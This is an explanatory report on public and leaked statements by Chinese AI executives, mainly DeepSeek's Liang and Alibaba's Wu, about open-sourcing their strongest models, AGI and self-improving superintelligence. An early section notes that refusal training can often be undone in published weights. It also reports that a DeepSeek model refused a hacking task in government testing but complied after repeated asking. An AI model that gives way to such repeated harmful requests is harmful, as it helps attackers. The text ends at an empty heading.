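# Chinese AI leaders' public statements on open-sourcing AGI or superintelligence

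## The companies, the speakers and what they mean by open

Chinese companies publish many of the most capable AI models that anyone can download, and several of their leaders have said they will keep doing so. Some said this while naming artificial general intelligence (AGI), or the superintelligence that might follow it, as their goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, did so at an investor meeting whose contents leaked, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, did so in a keynote speech. If they do what they said, the most powerful technology their companies ever build will be available to anyone with the machines to run it. But these companies also need revenue, and they answer to the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs (the party-state), so it is unclear how far their leaders can commit them to this.

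### Open weights, open source and closed models

A trained AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker, though Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars in hardware to work at full capacity. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights. If the developer keeps them private, the model is closed, and outsiders can use it only through an app or an API, a paid connection that carries their requests to servers the developer controls.

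Chinese executives usually mean open weights when they say *kaiyuan*, "open source". Strictly, open source would also require the training code and training data, which would let others rebuild the model and not just run it. Companies rarely publish these. Journalists blur the distinction too. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a January 2025 Reuters profile carried by Fidelity, describes open-source models as ones whose "base code" is public. Open-weight licences also differ in whether they restrict use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, as restricted and the later Kimi K2.5 as unrestricted in its table of models.

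A developer can withdraw a closed model but not published weights. In June 2026 the US government ordered that foreign nationals should have no access to the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains that monitoring, automated filters and user bans all depend on control over access, which a developer permanently loses once strangers hold copies on private machines. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. That training remains in the published weights, but people who have the weights can often undo it. AISI's testers did not need to undo it in DeepSeek's V4-Pro,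 which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after they asked again a few times.

The same permanence appeals to users, who get a model that no provider can alter or discontinue. It also means that a company's promise of openness matters only for models it has not yet published. DeepSeek, for example, cannot take back the models it has already published, but a company can change its mind about unpublished models until it uploads them.

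### Six companies

Liang controls DeepSeek, which he founded in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund he had started with two university classmates. He held 67.4% of DeepSeek in November 2026, down from 81.65% in June, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The company is preparing for a possible stock-market listing in 2027. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* reports that its newer shareholders include the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, the chipmaker SMIC and the internet group Tencent. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. By the time of the Reuters profile, DeepSeek had decided to make all its models open.

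Alibaba, the listed e-commerce and cloud group that Wu runs, develops the Qwen models and publishes some of them. In November 2026 it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, with closed weights, and less than three weeks later it released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model for local use, as TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports. The flagship has 2.4 trillion parameters, roughly seventy times as many as the smaller model, which has 35 billion going by its name. Epoch AI's table lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API, so *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) is at best partly right to present the closed flagship as a departure from earlier ones.

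Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, founded it in early 2023, and its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that, to prepare for the Hong Kong listing, Moonshot had to unwind an overseas holding structure after Chinese regulators brought in new rules. Moonshot publishes the weights of its leading models, sometimes after the models themselves. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, with the weights due at the end of the month.

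Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Zhang Peng was its chief executive when it went public. Dinheiro Vivo's *Chinesa Moonshot conclui ronda de financiamento antes de entrar na bolsa* mentions the listing as one of several prominent ones by Chinese AI companies. ByteDance, the privately held company behind TikTok, makes Doubao, one of China's most widely used models. Zhang Yiming founded the company, and Liang Rubo succeeded him as chief executive in 2021. According to Business Standard, Z.ai and ByteDance, like Alibaba, offer both closed and open-weight models.

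Baidu is a publicly traded search company that Robin Li co-founded and has long led. It kept its Ernie models closed for years before publishing the weights of the Ernie 4.5 family in 2025.

Openness at Alibaba and ByteDance covers part of their product range. DeepSeek has made it a policy, which Liang, who holds two-thirds of the shares, could reverse more or less alone.

### AGI, superintelligence and self-iteration

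AGI and superintelligence have no settled meanings. Here, AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. OpenAI defines it, in Reuters' paraphrase, as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. A system could be very good at paid work but still poor at original mathematics, for example. There is therefore no agreed point at which a company that promised to publish AGI would have to do so. It could publish a strong model and say it had kept its promise, or withhold one on the ground that the model goes beyond what anybody had promised. Speakers who give their own definitions should be held to them.

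Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) means AI that surpasses people in most fields. Wu uses the term for AI that also improves itself. Chinese speakers use a related term, "self-iteration", for AI that develops its own successor. If a model could do the research that leads to the next model, anyone with its weights and enough computing power could use it to produce later models. A company with such a model would have a much stronger reason not to release its best system than any company has today.

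### How far open models trail closed ones

Whether a promise covers a company's strongest model matters because the best open models are now months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open model, then scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. The average gap the previous autumn had been around three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

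The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives a newer general figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when a model with the same score had its weights published. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had arrived. The figure therefore depends on the day of measurement and is lowest just after a release. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind on its first day, and Kimi K3 was 95. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, about three months further than Moonshot's.

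Other assessments from the same weeks are gloomier for the Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, includes a projection that the gap could grow to nine months, compared with the 93 days Raschka measured. The reasons given are tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output. The article also cites the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, however, so the difference between those scores is not a reliable measure of how the gap has changed.

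The lag appears longer for hacking skills. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, and the better one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models from about four months earlier on 70 short tasks. The lag was nearly seven months on simulated networks, where a model has to carry an attack through many steps. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures cannot show whether the gap widened again over the summer. AISI also warned against applying its result to other abilities.

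AISI regards the interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A company shortens the interval by publishing its strongest model as soon as it is finished, and lengthens it by publishing only smaller or older models. The best closed models are American, so the interval is currently an American lead over China. If a Chinese company caught up and still published everything, the interval would disappear.

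All these comparisons leave out private models, and Raschka points out that a laboratory may have reached a given score earlier with one. A company may use its strongest model only internally, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has published its best unless they know what else it has. Closed models are not always better than open ones, however. In scores published by Alibaba, its closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, got 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the computer's command line, while the open Kimi K3.1 got 67.2.

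### How to read a promise of openness

Given all this, three questions are worth putting to every statement.

1. Does it name AGI or superintelligence, or only models in general?
2. Does it cover the strongest model, or only some models?
3. Does it state conditions or exceptions?

The first question helps readers avoid combining separate remarks. In the Reuters profile, Liang calls open source a "cultural practice" and separately says, "Our goal is still to go for AGI". *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he repeated the goal to investors in May 2026. He doesn't promise to publish AGI in either remark, though a reader who combines them may conclude that he intends to.

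It matters which models a statement covers. At the end of 2026, Alibaba had published the small Qwen4 model but not the flagship, so saying that it publishes Qwen4 would have been only partly true. Conditions may be sensible, and can concern the licence, what regulators permit, or timing, as with the weights of Kimi K3. A speaker who states no conditions has either made a very strong promise or not thought about the hard cases, and readers can seldom tell which from the statement alone.

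A speaker's accountability for a statement also depends on the setting. He is most accountable for a keynote, because he chose the words, spoke under his company's name and was usually recorded. An on-the-record interview comes close, although an editor has selected and trimmed the answers. A press report is weaker, particularly when it paraphrases or relies on unnamed people, and ten newspapers carrying the same agency story still count as one source. A leaked transcript is weakest, because the speaker has not confirmed it and can disown it, and someone else may have written it down from memory. This order does not rank statements by candour, since a founder may tell investors privately what he would never say on stage, but may just as easily tell them what they want to hear.

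Small changes in wording can alter meaning as statements are reported and translated. The Straits Times reports that Liang's stake is 67.4%, down "from 81.65% in June", while The Standard reports that it fell from 81.65% to 67.4% in June, so the two give different dates for the sale. Webster points out that Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, so an exception for "safety" in one English translation may be an exception for "national security" in another. He also traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed, in which it meant sharing technology in a broad sense. An executive who uses the phrase now may mean downloadable weights or something much looser.

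## Liang Wenfeng: the strongest model will also be open

Liang rarely speaks in public, so outsiders know his views on open models mainly from three texts. Two are interviews with the Chinese business outlet Waves, published in May 2023 and July 2024, which Reuters called rare. The third is a transcript of a meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, which leaked that July. It is the least reliable, but it contains his boldest claim, that DeepSeek's strongest model will probably be open too.

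### The Waves interviews

In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the journalist Yu Lili asked Liang how DeepSeek, High-Flyer's newly named AI company, would make money. He said it could "share most of our training results publicly" and combine that with a business. He wanted even small apps to be able to use large models cheaply, and he didn't want a few people and companies to monopolise the technology. He added that the big companies might tie their models to their own platforms, "while ours are open". He also told Yu that DeepSeek was "going to do AGI". But he described the plan to share results as the company's thinking at the time, and "most" left room for exceptions.

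Yu interviewed Liang again in July 2024, after DeepSeek's V2 model had set off a price war among Chinese developers. In *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's annotated translation of the interview, she said that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both started open and later closed their models, and asked, "Will you change to closed source later on?" Liang answered, "We will not change to closed source," explaining that "having a strong technical ecosystem first is more important."

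Liang's refusal is unqualified and covers the whole company. His reason is less firm because it includes the word "first", which also appears in the other English translation. He was describing an industry in which other companies build products on DeepSeek's models while DeepSeek concentrates on research. He did not say whether openness would still matter as much once that industry existed.

Earlier in the interview, Yu had asked what would protect a company that gave away its inventions. She gave the example of multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had released that May and which sharply reduces the memory a model needs. Liang replied that with a disruptive technology, a closed company's advantage is temporary, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's value lay in its team, which accumulates know-how and a culture of innovation as it works.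 Open source and published papers "do not cost us anything", he said, and engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said it earned the company respect and made it attractive to join.

These are good reasons for publishing research, but they apply less well to releasing finished models. Liang pointed out that Nvidia's chips take time and money to reproduce even though they contain no real secrets. Published weights don't have to be reproduced, so a competitor with enough hardware can run them on the day they appear. Liang's answer by 2026 was that running a large model cheaply takes engineering skill that most companies lack.

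### How far to trust the transcript

The May 2026 online meeting was part of DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The Chinese outlet Guiji Guancha Pro, whose article Sinocism (2026) published in English, noted that the round broke Liang's earlier principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". According to the transcript, the host asked the investors not to pass on sensitive figures or share screen recordings.

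A PDF of the transcript was spreading on Chinese social media by the night of 22 July. The business site Huxiu reprinted it the next morning as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (虎嗅网, 2026), which means roughly "The Liang Wenfeng talk from a WeChat group (full text)". Huxiu warned that it had not checked the original recording and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text. Speech-recognition software had produced the transcript, an AI system had tidied it, and nobody had separated the speakers, so names, numbers and phrasing might be wrong.

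In a more confident account, National Business Daily reporters Li and Wen (李 and 温) wrote in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026) that institutional investors in DeepSeek had verified both the May meeting and the content. The reporters wrote that the meeting lasted three hours and 44 minutes and that Liang spoke for the first two and a half hours. Three days later, Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had not officially confirmed the document.

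*The DeepSeek Thesis*, an August 2026 ChinaTalk commentary, says Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round and delayed plans for a stock-market listing. It does not name who first reported this. If true, it suggests that the transcript is largely genuine and that Liang never meant the public to treat his remarks as a pledge.

The anonymous investors whom Li and Wen consulted vouched for the 34,000-character text as a whole, which does not guarantee every word. Huxiu's version mistakenly has Liang describe "not open-sourcing" as a benefit that DeepSeek passes on to others. The version hosted by the financial site Gelonghui has "open-sourcing", which is the only reading that makes sense, since he goes on to say that this pleases employees, competitors and the public. The extra "not" also appears in Tencent Tech's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, an edited selection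 of 118 remarks. Tencent was among the investors, yet its news arm seems to have worked from the same faulty file.

Late on 22 July, the outlet elsewhere published *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (elsewhere, 2026), which contains 52 remarks from the meeting and gives the transcript some separate support. The outlet said it had collected the remarks from several sources over the previous month, and their wording differs slightly from the PDF's. Some may still have come from the PDF, which was already circulating. Together, these accounts make it very likely that Liang argued roughly what the transcript attributes to him, but they are poor evidence for any exact phrase.

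### What he told the investors

In the Gelonghui text, the fullest in Chinese, Liang said "我们最强的模型可能也是会开源的" ("our strongest model will probably also be open-source"). He saw no necessary benefit in closing it, and said he could not see what ByteDance gained by keeping its model closed.

The word 可能 can mean anything from "may" to "probably". Reuters kept the hedge when it relayed a report by the state-owned outlet Yicai, writing that DeepSeek was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open. Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技), in *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), printed the full sentence but left 可能 out of its heading and summary, and Huxiu's summary has no hedge either. Many readers will therefore have seen a firmer promise than the one in the transcript.

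It is hard to judge how much the hedge matters. It may be habit, since Liang uses 可能 throughout the talk, even to announce what he is about to discuss, and elsewhere noted that he usually left himself room. But on the same afternoon he said that DeepSeek would definitely achieve AGI if its team stayed together, and he did not express that kind of certainty about the strongest model being open.

He was blunter about whether the model DeepSeek publishes is the one it runs itself. "是一样的", he said ("It's the same"). DeepSeek would not publish a weaker model and deploy a better one. He was discussing DeepSeek's consumer service and the worry that Tencent, with far more traffic, could host DeepSeek's open model and take its users. His answer covers only the models DeepSeek offers to the public, so the company could still have a better one in testing or in use by its researchers. He also told the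 investors to expect the next release around the end of June, so in May DeepSeek presumably already had something newer than its public model.

Liang's first stated reason for openness was DeepSeek's vision. "这个愿景本身就要求开源" ("the vision itself requires open source"), he said, adding that he could not organise his staff without that vision. He thought Zhipu, by contrast, was open only reluctantly. DeepSeek's vision exists only in practice, so nobody can look up what it requires. Liang said that the company had never written it down and that employees might each understand it differently.

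Liang's employees may hold him to open release more effectively than a written commitment would. He said his authority rested on consensus and that he could push through only what his staff already agreed with. He also said the company's one core interest was keeping the team together. He recalled employees cheering in the company chat group when DeepSeek cut one model's price to a quarter of what it had been. Researchers who joined partly because DeepSeek publishes its work might leave if it stopped, and he could not use his majority shareholding to bring them back.

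Liang also told the investors that open source meant explaining the work clearly enough for others to reproduce it, and that anyone who failed could ask him how. He was willing to help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot too. His only worry about companies that hosted DeepSeek's models was that they might get details wrong and have worse results or higher costs. Helping others reproduce the work is closer to open source in the strict sense than releasing only weights, although he didn't offer to publish training data.

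### The restraint argument

Liang's second reason was a commercial strategy he called *kezhi* (克制), or "restraint". He returned to it several times over the afternoon, and his remarks are put in order below.

1. AI will become enormous. Liang supposed that it might eventually account for 10% of GDP. An ordinary software market might be worth a few billion dollars a year, so a company that gave its product away could lose most of a small market. A small share of AI would still be a fortune.
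2. No company can keep all of it. One that tried would meet resistance, and others would find ways to stop it. History would "abandon" such a company, he said.
3. Competitors who want less will beat those who want more. A company that aims to take 5% of the world's GDP will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%. This stops only where a company earns too little to survive.
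4. A company therefore needs a mechanism that limits its own gains. Open models are one part of that restraint and modest prices another.
5. Restraint makes success more likely. Employees feel proud of what they give away and stay together, and outsiders have less reason to treat the company as an enemy. Liang cared more about the chance of achieving AGI than about his share of the proceeds.

The last step is clearer as algebra, although Liang did not put it this way. Let *V* be the total value of AGI, *s* the share of it that DeepSeek would keep and *p* the probability that DeepSeek builds it. The expected gain is *p* × *s* × *V*. Openness lowers *s* and, if Liang is right, raises *p*. The expected gain increases if *p* rises by a larger factor than *s* falls. If publishing its models halved DeepSeek's share, its chance of success would have to more than double, say from 20% to over 40%.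 He would object that DeepSeek gives up almost nothing by being open, because step three means a cheaper rival would take the larger share anyway.

The argument supports modest prices much more strongly than it supports publishing weights. Step three is about how much a company charges, and a company can charge little for a closed model. Publishing weights makes it believable that DeepSeek will keep its prices modest, because someone else could host the same model for less if DeepSeek raised them sharply. But this only applies to models it has already published, and DeepSeek could keep the next one private.

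The lack of a monopoly also doesn't mean that companies must give their models away. Liang himself expected China to end up with three or four serious model developers, perhaps two large companies and two small ones. Four companies could divide the market and compete on price without any of them holding a monopoly or releasing its weights.

His main evidence is DeepSeek's own success. He told the investors that the company had started with little money, few chips and no reputation, and that he could not explain its progress without pointing to its restraint. Yu's 2023 article suggests another explanation. High-Flyer had spent 1 billion yuan on a computing cluster with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. By one count she cites, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such processors at the time. DeepSeek may have succeeded because of its engineers, its openness or the hedge fund's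 machines, and one company's history is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

Liang also described openness in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the 2024 interview, he described it as involving no loss. In 2026, he described it as a sacrifice that a company makes in order to gain more later, yet he also insisted that DeepSeek had lost no users or revenue by it. The two descriptions are compatible only under a condition that he stated himself: openness does no harm as long as DeepSeek is content with what he considers a reasonable profit. He conceded that open models would be an obstacle for a company that wanted far more.

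Liang's argument is weakest when AGI is close. On his account, restraint is worthwhile because it raises the chance of building AGI. If openness halves DeepSeek's share, it has to at least double that chance to be worthwhile, which is impossible once the chance is above 50%. After DeepSeek has built AGI, this part of the argument gives no reason to publish it.

Liang compared the revenue DeepSeek had passed up so far to sesame seeds, with a watermelon still to come, but he did not say who should get that larger reward. He said he did not even need to consider what position DeepSeek would occupy in the business that AGI would bring, or what its business model would be, because an opportunity that large would provide a way. This leaves undecided whether DeepSeek would stay open after AGI.

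### The road to AGI

Liang told the investors that AGI was DeepSeek's long-term goal and described the route as a staircase on which each step depends on those below it. The first step was the language model. In 2025 the field added chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in stages before answering. The step for 2026 was agents, which use a model to carry out longer tasks. Liang said that each method eventually reaches a limit, and that chain of thought had taken models past the best humans at competition mathematics and programming without producing AGI.

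He expected agents to reach their limit too, because they lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from work after training ends. In his example, an employee who has been at a company for two months and hears "fetch Xiao Wang" knows who that is, while an AI model needs to be told who Xiao Wang is, what his job is, where to find him and what to watch out for. Liang said current models already outperform people when given complete context and instructions, but nobody can supply the complete context of a job. A model that could spend two months learning like an employee could replace people almost everywhere.

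Self-iteration would follow, because a model that learns continually could do everything humans can do, including research, and so could develop its own successor. Liang called this a "singularity" but then corrected himself, since he expects a long and gradual change. He told an investor that there would be no critical point, but that progress could become non-linear because AI speeds up AI research. Embodied intelligence, meaning robots that do housework or look after the elderly, comes last in his order. By then the models could do most of the development, sparing his staff work he regarded as miserable.

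Liang said that AGI must, at a minimum, be able to learn continually. In a partial translation of the questions and answers by the consultancy Momentum Works (2026), he says that, leaving robots aside, DeepSeek wants AGI to "iterate the next version of the model". Liang therefore sees building its own successor as close to the purpose of AGI.

In one exchange, the software probably transcribed "embodied intelligence" as "general intelligence", which confuses the order of DeepSeek's plans. An investor asks why DeepSeek would solve continual learning before "general intelligence", and whether it plans to build that as well, which is an odd question for a company whose goal is AGI. Liang answers that building it by hand is tiring and takes a great deal of labour, which is how he had earlier described embodied intelligence.

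Liang gave the investors no date for AGI. He said nobody in the world had a working method for continual learning. He compared the search for one to a lucky dip that anyone can try, and said it needed ideas far more than chips. He thought Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones within the year, but said this would not be AGI.

### Would he publish a model that improves itself?

Liang told investors that DeepSeek's strongest model would probably be open and that AGI would build its own successors. He did not say whether DeepSeek would open-source an AGI that could do this, and no investor asked him.

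Read literally, Liang's words cover a self-improving model, since it would at some point be DeepSeek's strongest and he made no exception for it. He said openness could last for the long term, and he presented it as a requirement of the vision that has AGI as its goal. ChinaTalk read the leaked minutes and concluded that Liang seems to assume, without saying so, that future systems and eventually AGI will be open.

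Liang's reasons for openness give grounds to doubt that DeepSeek's strongest model will be open. In 2024 he said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, because rivals catch up. That might stop being true of a company whose model speeds up its own research, particularly if progress becomes non-linear, as he expects. Publishing the weights would let rivals speed up their research too, and those with more computing power could benefit more. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and lacked the resources to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. In May 2026 DeepSeek was also behind, by six months to two years on his own loose estimate, so it gave away less by publishing its best model than a leader would.

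Liang said DeepSeek's next model should be useful first to DeepSeek itself and second to other users, because a model that helps its own developers is the fastest way to AGI. He considered a new release every two or three months comfortable. DeepSeek could use each model internally for that long before publishing it and still keep its promise. The delay would matter little today. But if self-iteration let the company produce a better model every month, a model published after three months would be three generations old, and DeepSeek's best model would always be unpublished.

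Liang's remarks most likely mean that he expects to publish a self-improving model but has not committed to doing so. They are also consistent with DeepSeek using the model privately before releasing it.

Liang may not have considered the reasons for holding a model back. ChinaTalk observed that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting, and the Gelonghui text contains no passage about them. ChinaTalk had already noted in its introduction to the 2024 interview that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned curiosity about AGI but neither safety nor the stakes for humanity. A founder is unlikely to dwell on catastrophe at a fundraising meeting, so his silence does not prove that he sees no danger. But he gave his views on openness without discussing the most common argument against it. The investors asked about chips, data, hallucinations and the eventual stock-market listing,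 but not what DeepSeek would do with a model that its own researchers thought too dangerous to publish.

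## Eddie Wu: open models on the way to superintelligence

In February 2025 Eddie Wu said that AGI was Alibaba's primary objective. That same month the company announced it would spend 380 billion yuan (US$53.2 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025).

Wu went further on 24 September 2025, in his keynote at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou. He made superintelligence the goal and said that Qwen was open by choice. Unlike Liang's leaked remarks, Wu's were public, and he made them as head of both Alibaba and its cloud business. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), an observer's account from the same day, describes the speech as a surprise, since the heads of big Chinese technology companies rarely talk about machines surpassing people.

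### The road past AGI

Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) includes a full English transcript of the keynote. Wu defined AGI as a system with general cognitive abilities like a person's, and said that achieving it now appeared inevitable. Its purpose would be to relieve people of 80% of their routine work. He described AGI as only "a new beginning", to be followed by self-improving superintelligence that would solve problems in medicine, materials and energy. Li Wenyao's *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (李文瑶, 2025), a Chinese report of the speech, describes this superintelligence as Alibaba's ultimate goal.

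Wu divided the route into three stages.

1. Emergence of intelligence, in which AI learns from people. This required a vast store of human knowledge in digital form, which decades of internet use had produced. Models trained on it learned to hold a conversation and then to reason in several steps.
2. Autonomous action, in which AI assists people. A person sets a goal, and the model breaks it into tasks and carries them out. To do this it must be able to use tools, meaning other software and eventually physical machines, and to write code. Wu thought coding was critical for long assignments, because a model that writes and tests its own programs can work like a team of engineers. He placed the industry at this stage in 2025.
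3. Self-iteration, in which AI surpasses people. This requires raw data from the physical world and the ability to learn without human teachers.

Wu illustrated the need for raw data with a car company planning next year's model. Its managers rely on customer surveys and internal discussion, so an AI system that advises them receives only what people have already summarised. If it had all the data from the vehicles, he said, it could design a far better car than the managers could through discussion. He compared this to self-driving software, which moved from hand-written rules to learning directly from sensor data.

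Wu expected models to learn without teachers by building their own training infrastructure, improving the flow of data into it, upgrading their own architecture and adjusting their parameters after every interaction. He expected many rounds of this to produce an early form of superintelligence, and technology to advance at an unimaginable speed once AI had crossed "that singularity". Liang also considers continual learning the missing piece, but he told his investors to expect no critical point. Wu gave no date for superintelligence. He was optimistic about how people would live with it and did not discuss its dangers in the transcript.

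Self-iteration would also change the effect of publishing a model, though Wu did not discuss this. Today a downloaded model is the same as the one on the developer's servers until the developer trains a new one. If models learned from every interaction, the published weights would be a snapshot, while the developer's own copy would keep learning from its customers. A company could publish its strongest model and soon be ahead of everyone who downloaded it.

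### Why a cloud company wants to be Android

Wu brought up openness while explaining how large models would change the computer industry. He expected them to become the next operating system, the layer between people and machines. People would program in ordinary language, and agents would replace most commercial software. He called API access, then the main way of using models, a primitive stage, comparing it to terminals connected to a shared mainframe. He said it lacked long-term memory, offered too little privacy, and was too slow for some purposes. He expected models to eventually run on every kind of device and update their own parameters there.

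For this reason, he made what he called a strategic choice that Qwen would be open and would try to become the Android of the AI era. Google publishes the base code of Android, its phone operating system, and earns money from the services people use on the phones that manufacturers build with it. But Google keeps many of its Android apps and services proprietary, so Alibaba could follow Android's example closely and still keep its most valuable model closed.

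Wu also predicted that computing would move to "super AI clouds", enormous networks of data centres, and that the world might have room for only five or six. They would sell AI in tokens, the small units of text that models process. He called tokens the electricity of the future, and Alibaba intended to make money by selling them through Alibaba Cloud.

Free models help such a company because using them takes computing power. A business may be able to run a small Qwen model on its own machines, but a large one is much harder to run. Alibaba's 2026 flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, which occupy 2.4 terabytes at one byte each. Alibaba's newest AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, has 216 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least twelve just to hold the model. Most businesses would rather rent that hardware, and Alibaba rents it out. KrASIA cites an estimate by the research firm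 Omdia that Alibaba had 35.8% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, more than the next three companies combined.

Other Alibaba executives have described this plan more bluntly than Wu. Joe Tsai, the group's chairman, said at the University of Hong Kong in November 2025 that Alibaba makes its money from cloud infrastructure, not models, according to 鉅亨網's *蔡崇信定義阿里AI新戰場*. Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's technology chief, told the Chinese news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) that some customers use Qwen through the API, and many other companies run the open models themselves on Alibaba Cloud. In Alibaba Group's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), Tsai contrasts companies like his with developers that only make models and struggle to earn money from open ones.

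Alibaba earns nothing, though, when a downloaded model runs on a competitor's cloud. Wu's forecast of five or six clouds matters to the plan because, in a market that concentrated, Alibaba could expect a good share of the demand its free models create. His forecast about devices is less helpful to Alibaba, since a model that runs on a phone needs less cloud computing. Wu expected devices and clouds to work together, with clouds supplying the vast majority of AI capability.

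Wu's plan also gives Alibaba little reason to publish its strongest model, though it supports publishing many others. Smaller open models can attract developers. Customers of a closed flagship model use Alibaba's computing power too, and may do so more reliably because they cannot run the model on another cloud.

Qwen has made much progress towards becoming the default choice for developers. 聯合新聞網's *阿里「千問」AI模型 下載量全球第一* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's. Developers had also built 151,448 models on Qwen. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, since automated systems may fetch the same model repeatedly, but the number of derivative models also suggests that Qwen is popular with developers.

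### "The LLM era" or "the ASI era"

Wu supported his choice with a prediction, and two English versions of it differ in one word. In the Geopolitechs transcript, he says that open-source models will create far more value than closed ones and reach far more uses "in the LLM era", referring to large language models, the kind of AI that companies sell today. In GMT8 Press' *Wu Yongming* (2025), a short news item that uses Wu's Chinese name, he makes the same prediction about "the ASI era", referring to artificial superintelligence. If the GMT8 Press version is right, he was talking about open models in a world with superintelligence.

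Wu very probably said "LLM". Neither version prints the Chinese sentence, so the evidence is indirect, but most of it supports the transcript. The transcript covers the whole speech, while the news item compresses it into a few lines and introduces superintelligence just before the disputed sentence, so a slip would be easy. The sentence also belongs to a passage about large models as operating systems, and Wu returns to superintelligence only later, when he discusses data centres. KrASIA, translating a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, wrote that Wu's company aims to be "the Android of the LLM era". A second newsroom therefore heard or read "LLM" in this part of the speech, although it used the term in a different phrase.

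A second translation, *Alibaba CEO Wu Yongming* (GMT8 Press, 2025), also has "ASI era". The two translations match almost sentence for sentence and probably come from the same Chinese summary, so they count as one source. Chinese outlets were also careless with the new abbreviation. For example, Huanqiu's report on Zhou expands ASI as "人工通用智能", which means artificial *general* intelligence.

The transcript page wrongly describes Qwen3-Max, the flagship model Alibaba launched that day, as open-source. The error is in the page's introductory summary of the day's news, not in Wu's speech, so it is weak evidence about the transcript's quality.

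Even in the "ASI era" version, Wu's statement is not a promise to release a superintelligence. He was comparing the value of open and closed models, and someone can believe that open models will be worth more in total while keeping the most powerful one private. His commitment was that Qwen, a family of several hundred models, had taken an open route, but he did not say that every model, or the strongest one, would be open.

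Wu did not promise in the keynote to release the weights of a superintelligence, and the reports of his later speeches contain no such promise. Liang's hedged sentence about DeepSeek's strongest model goes further than anything Wu said, though audiences could easily connect superintelligence with openness because Wu discussed both in one speech.

### Which flagships Alibaba published

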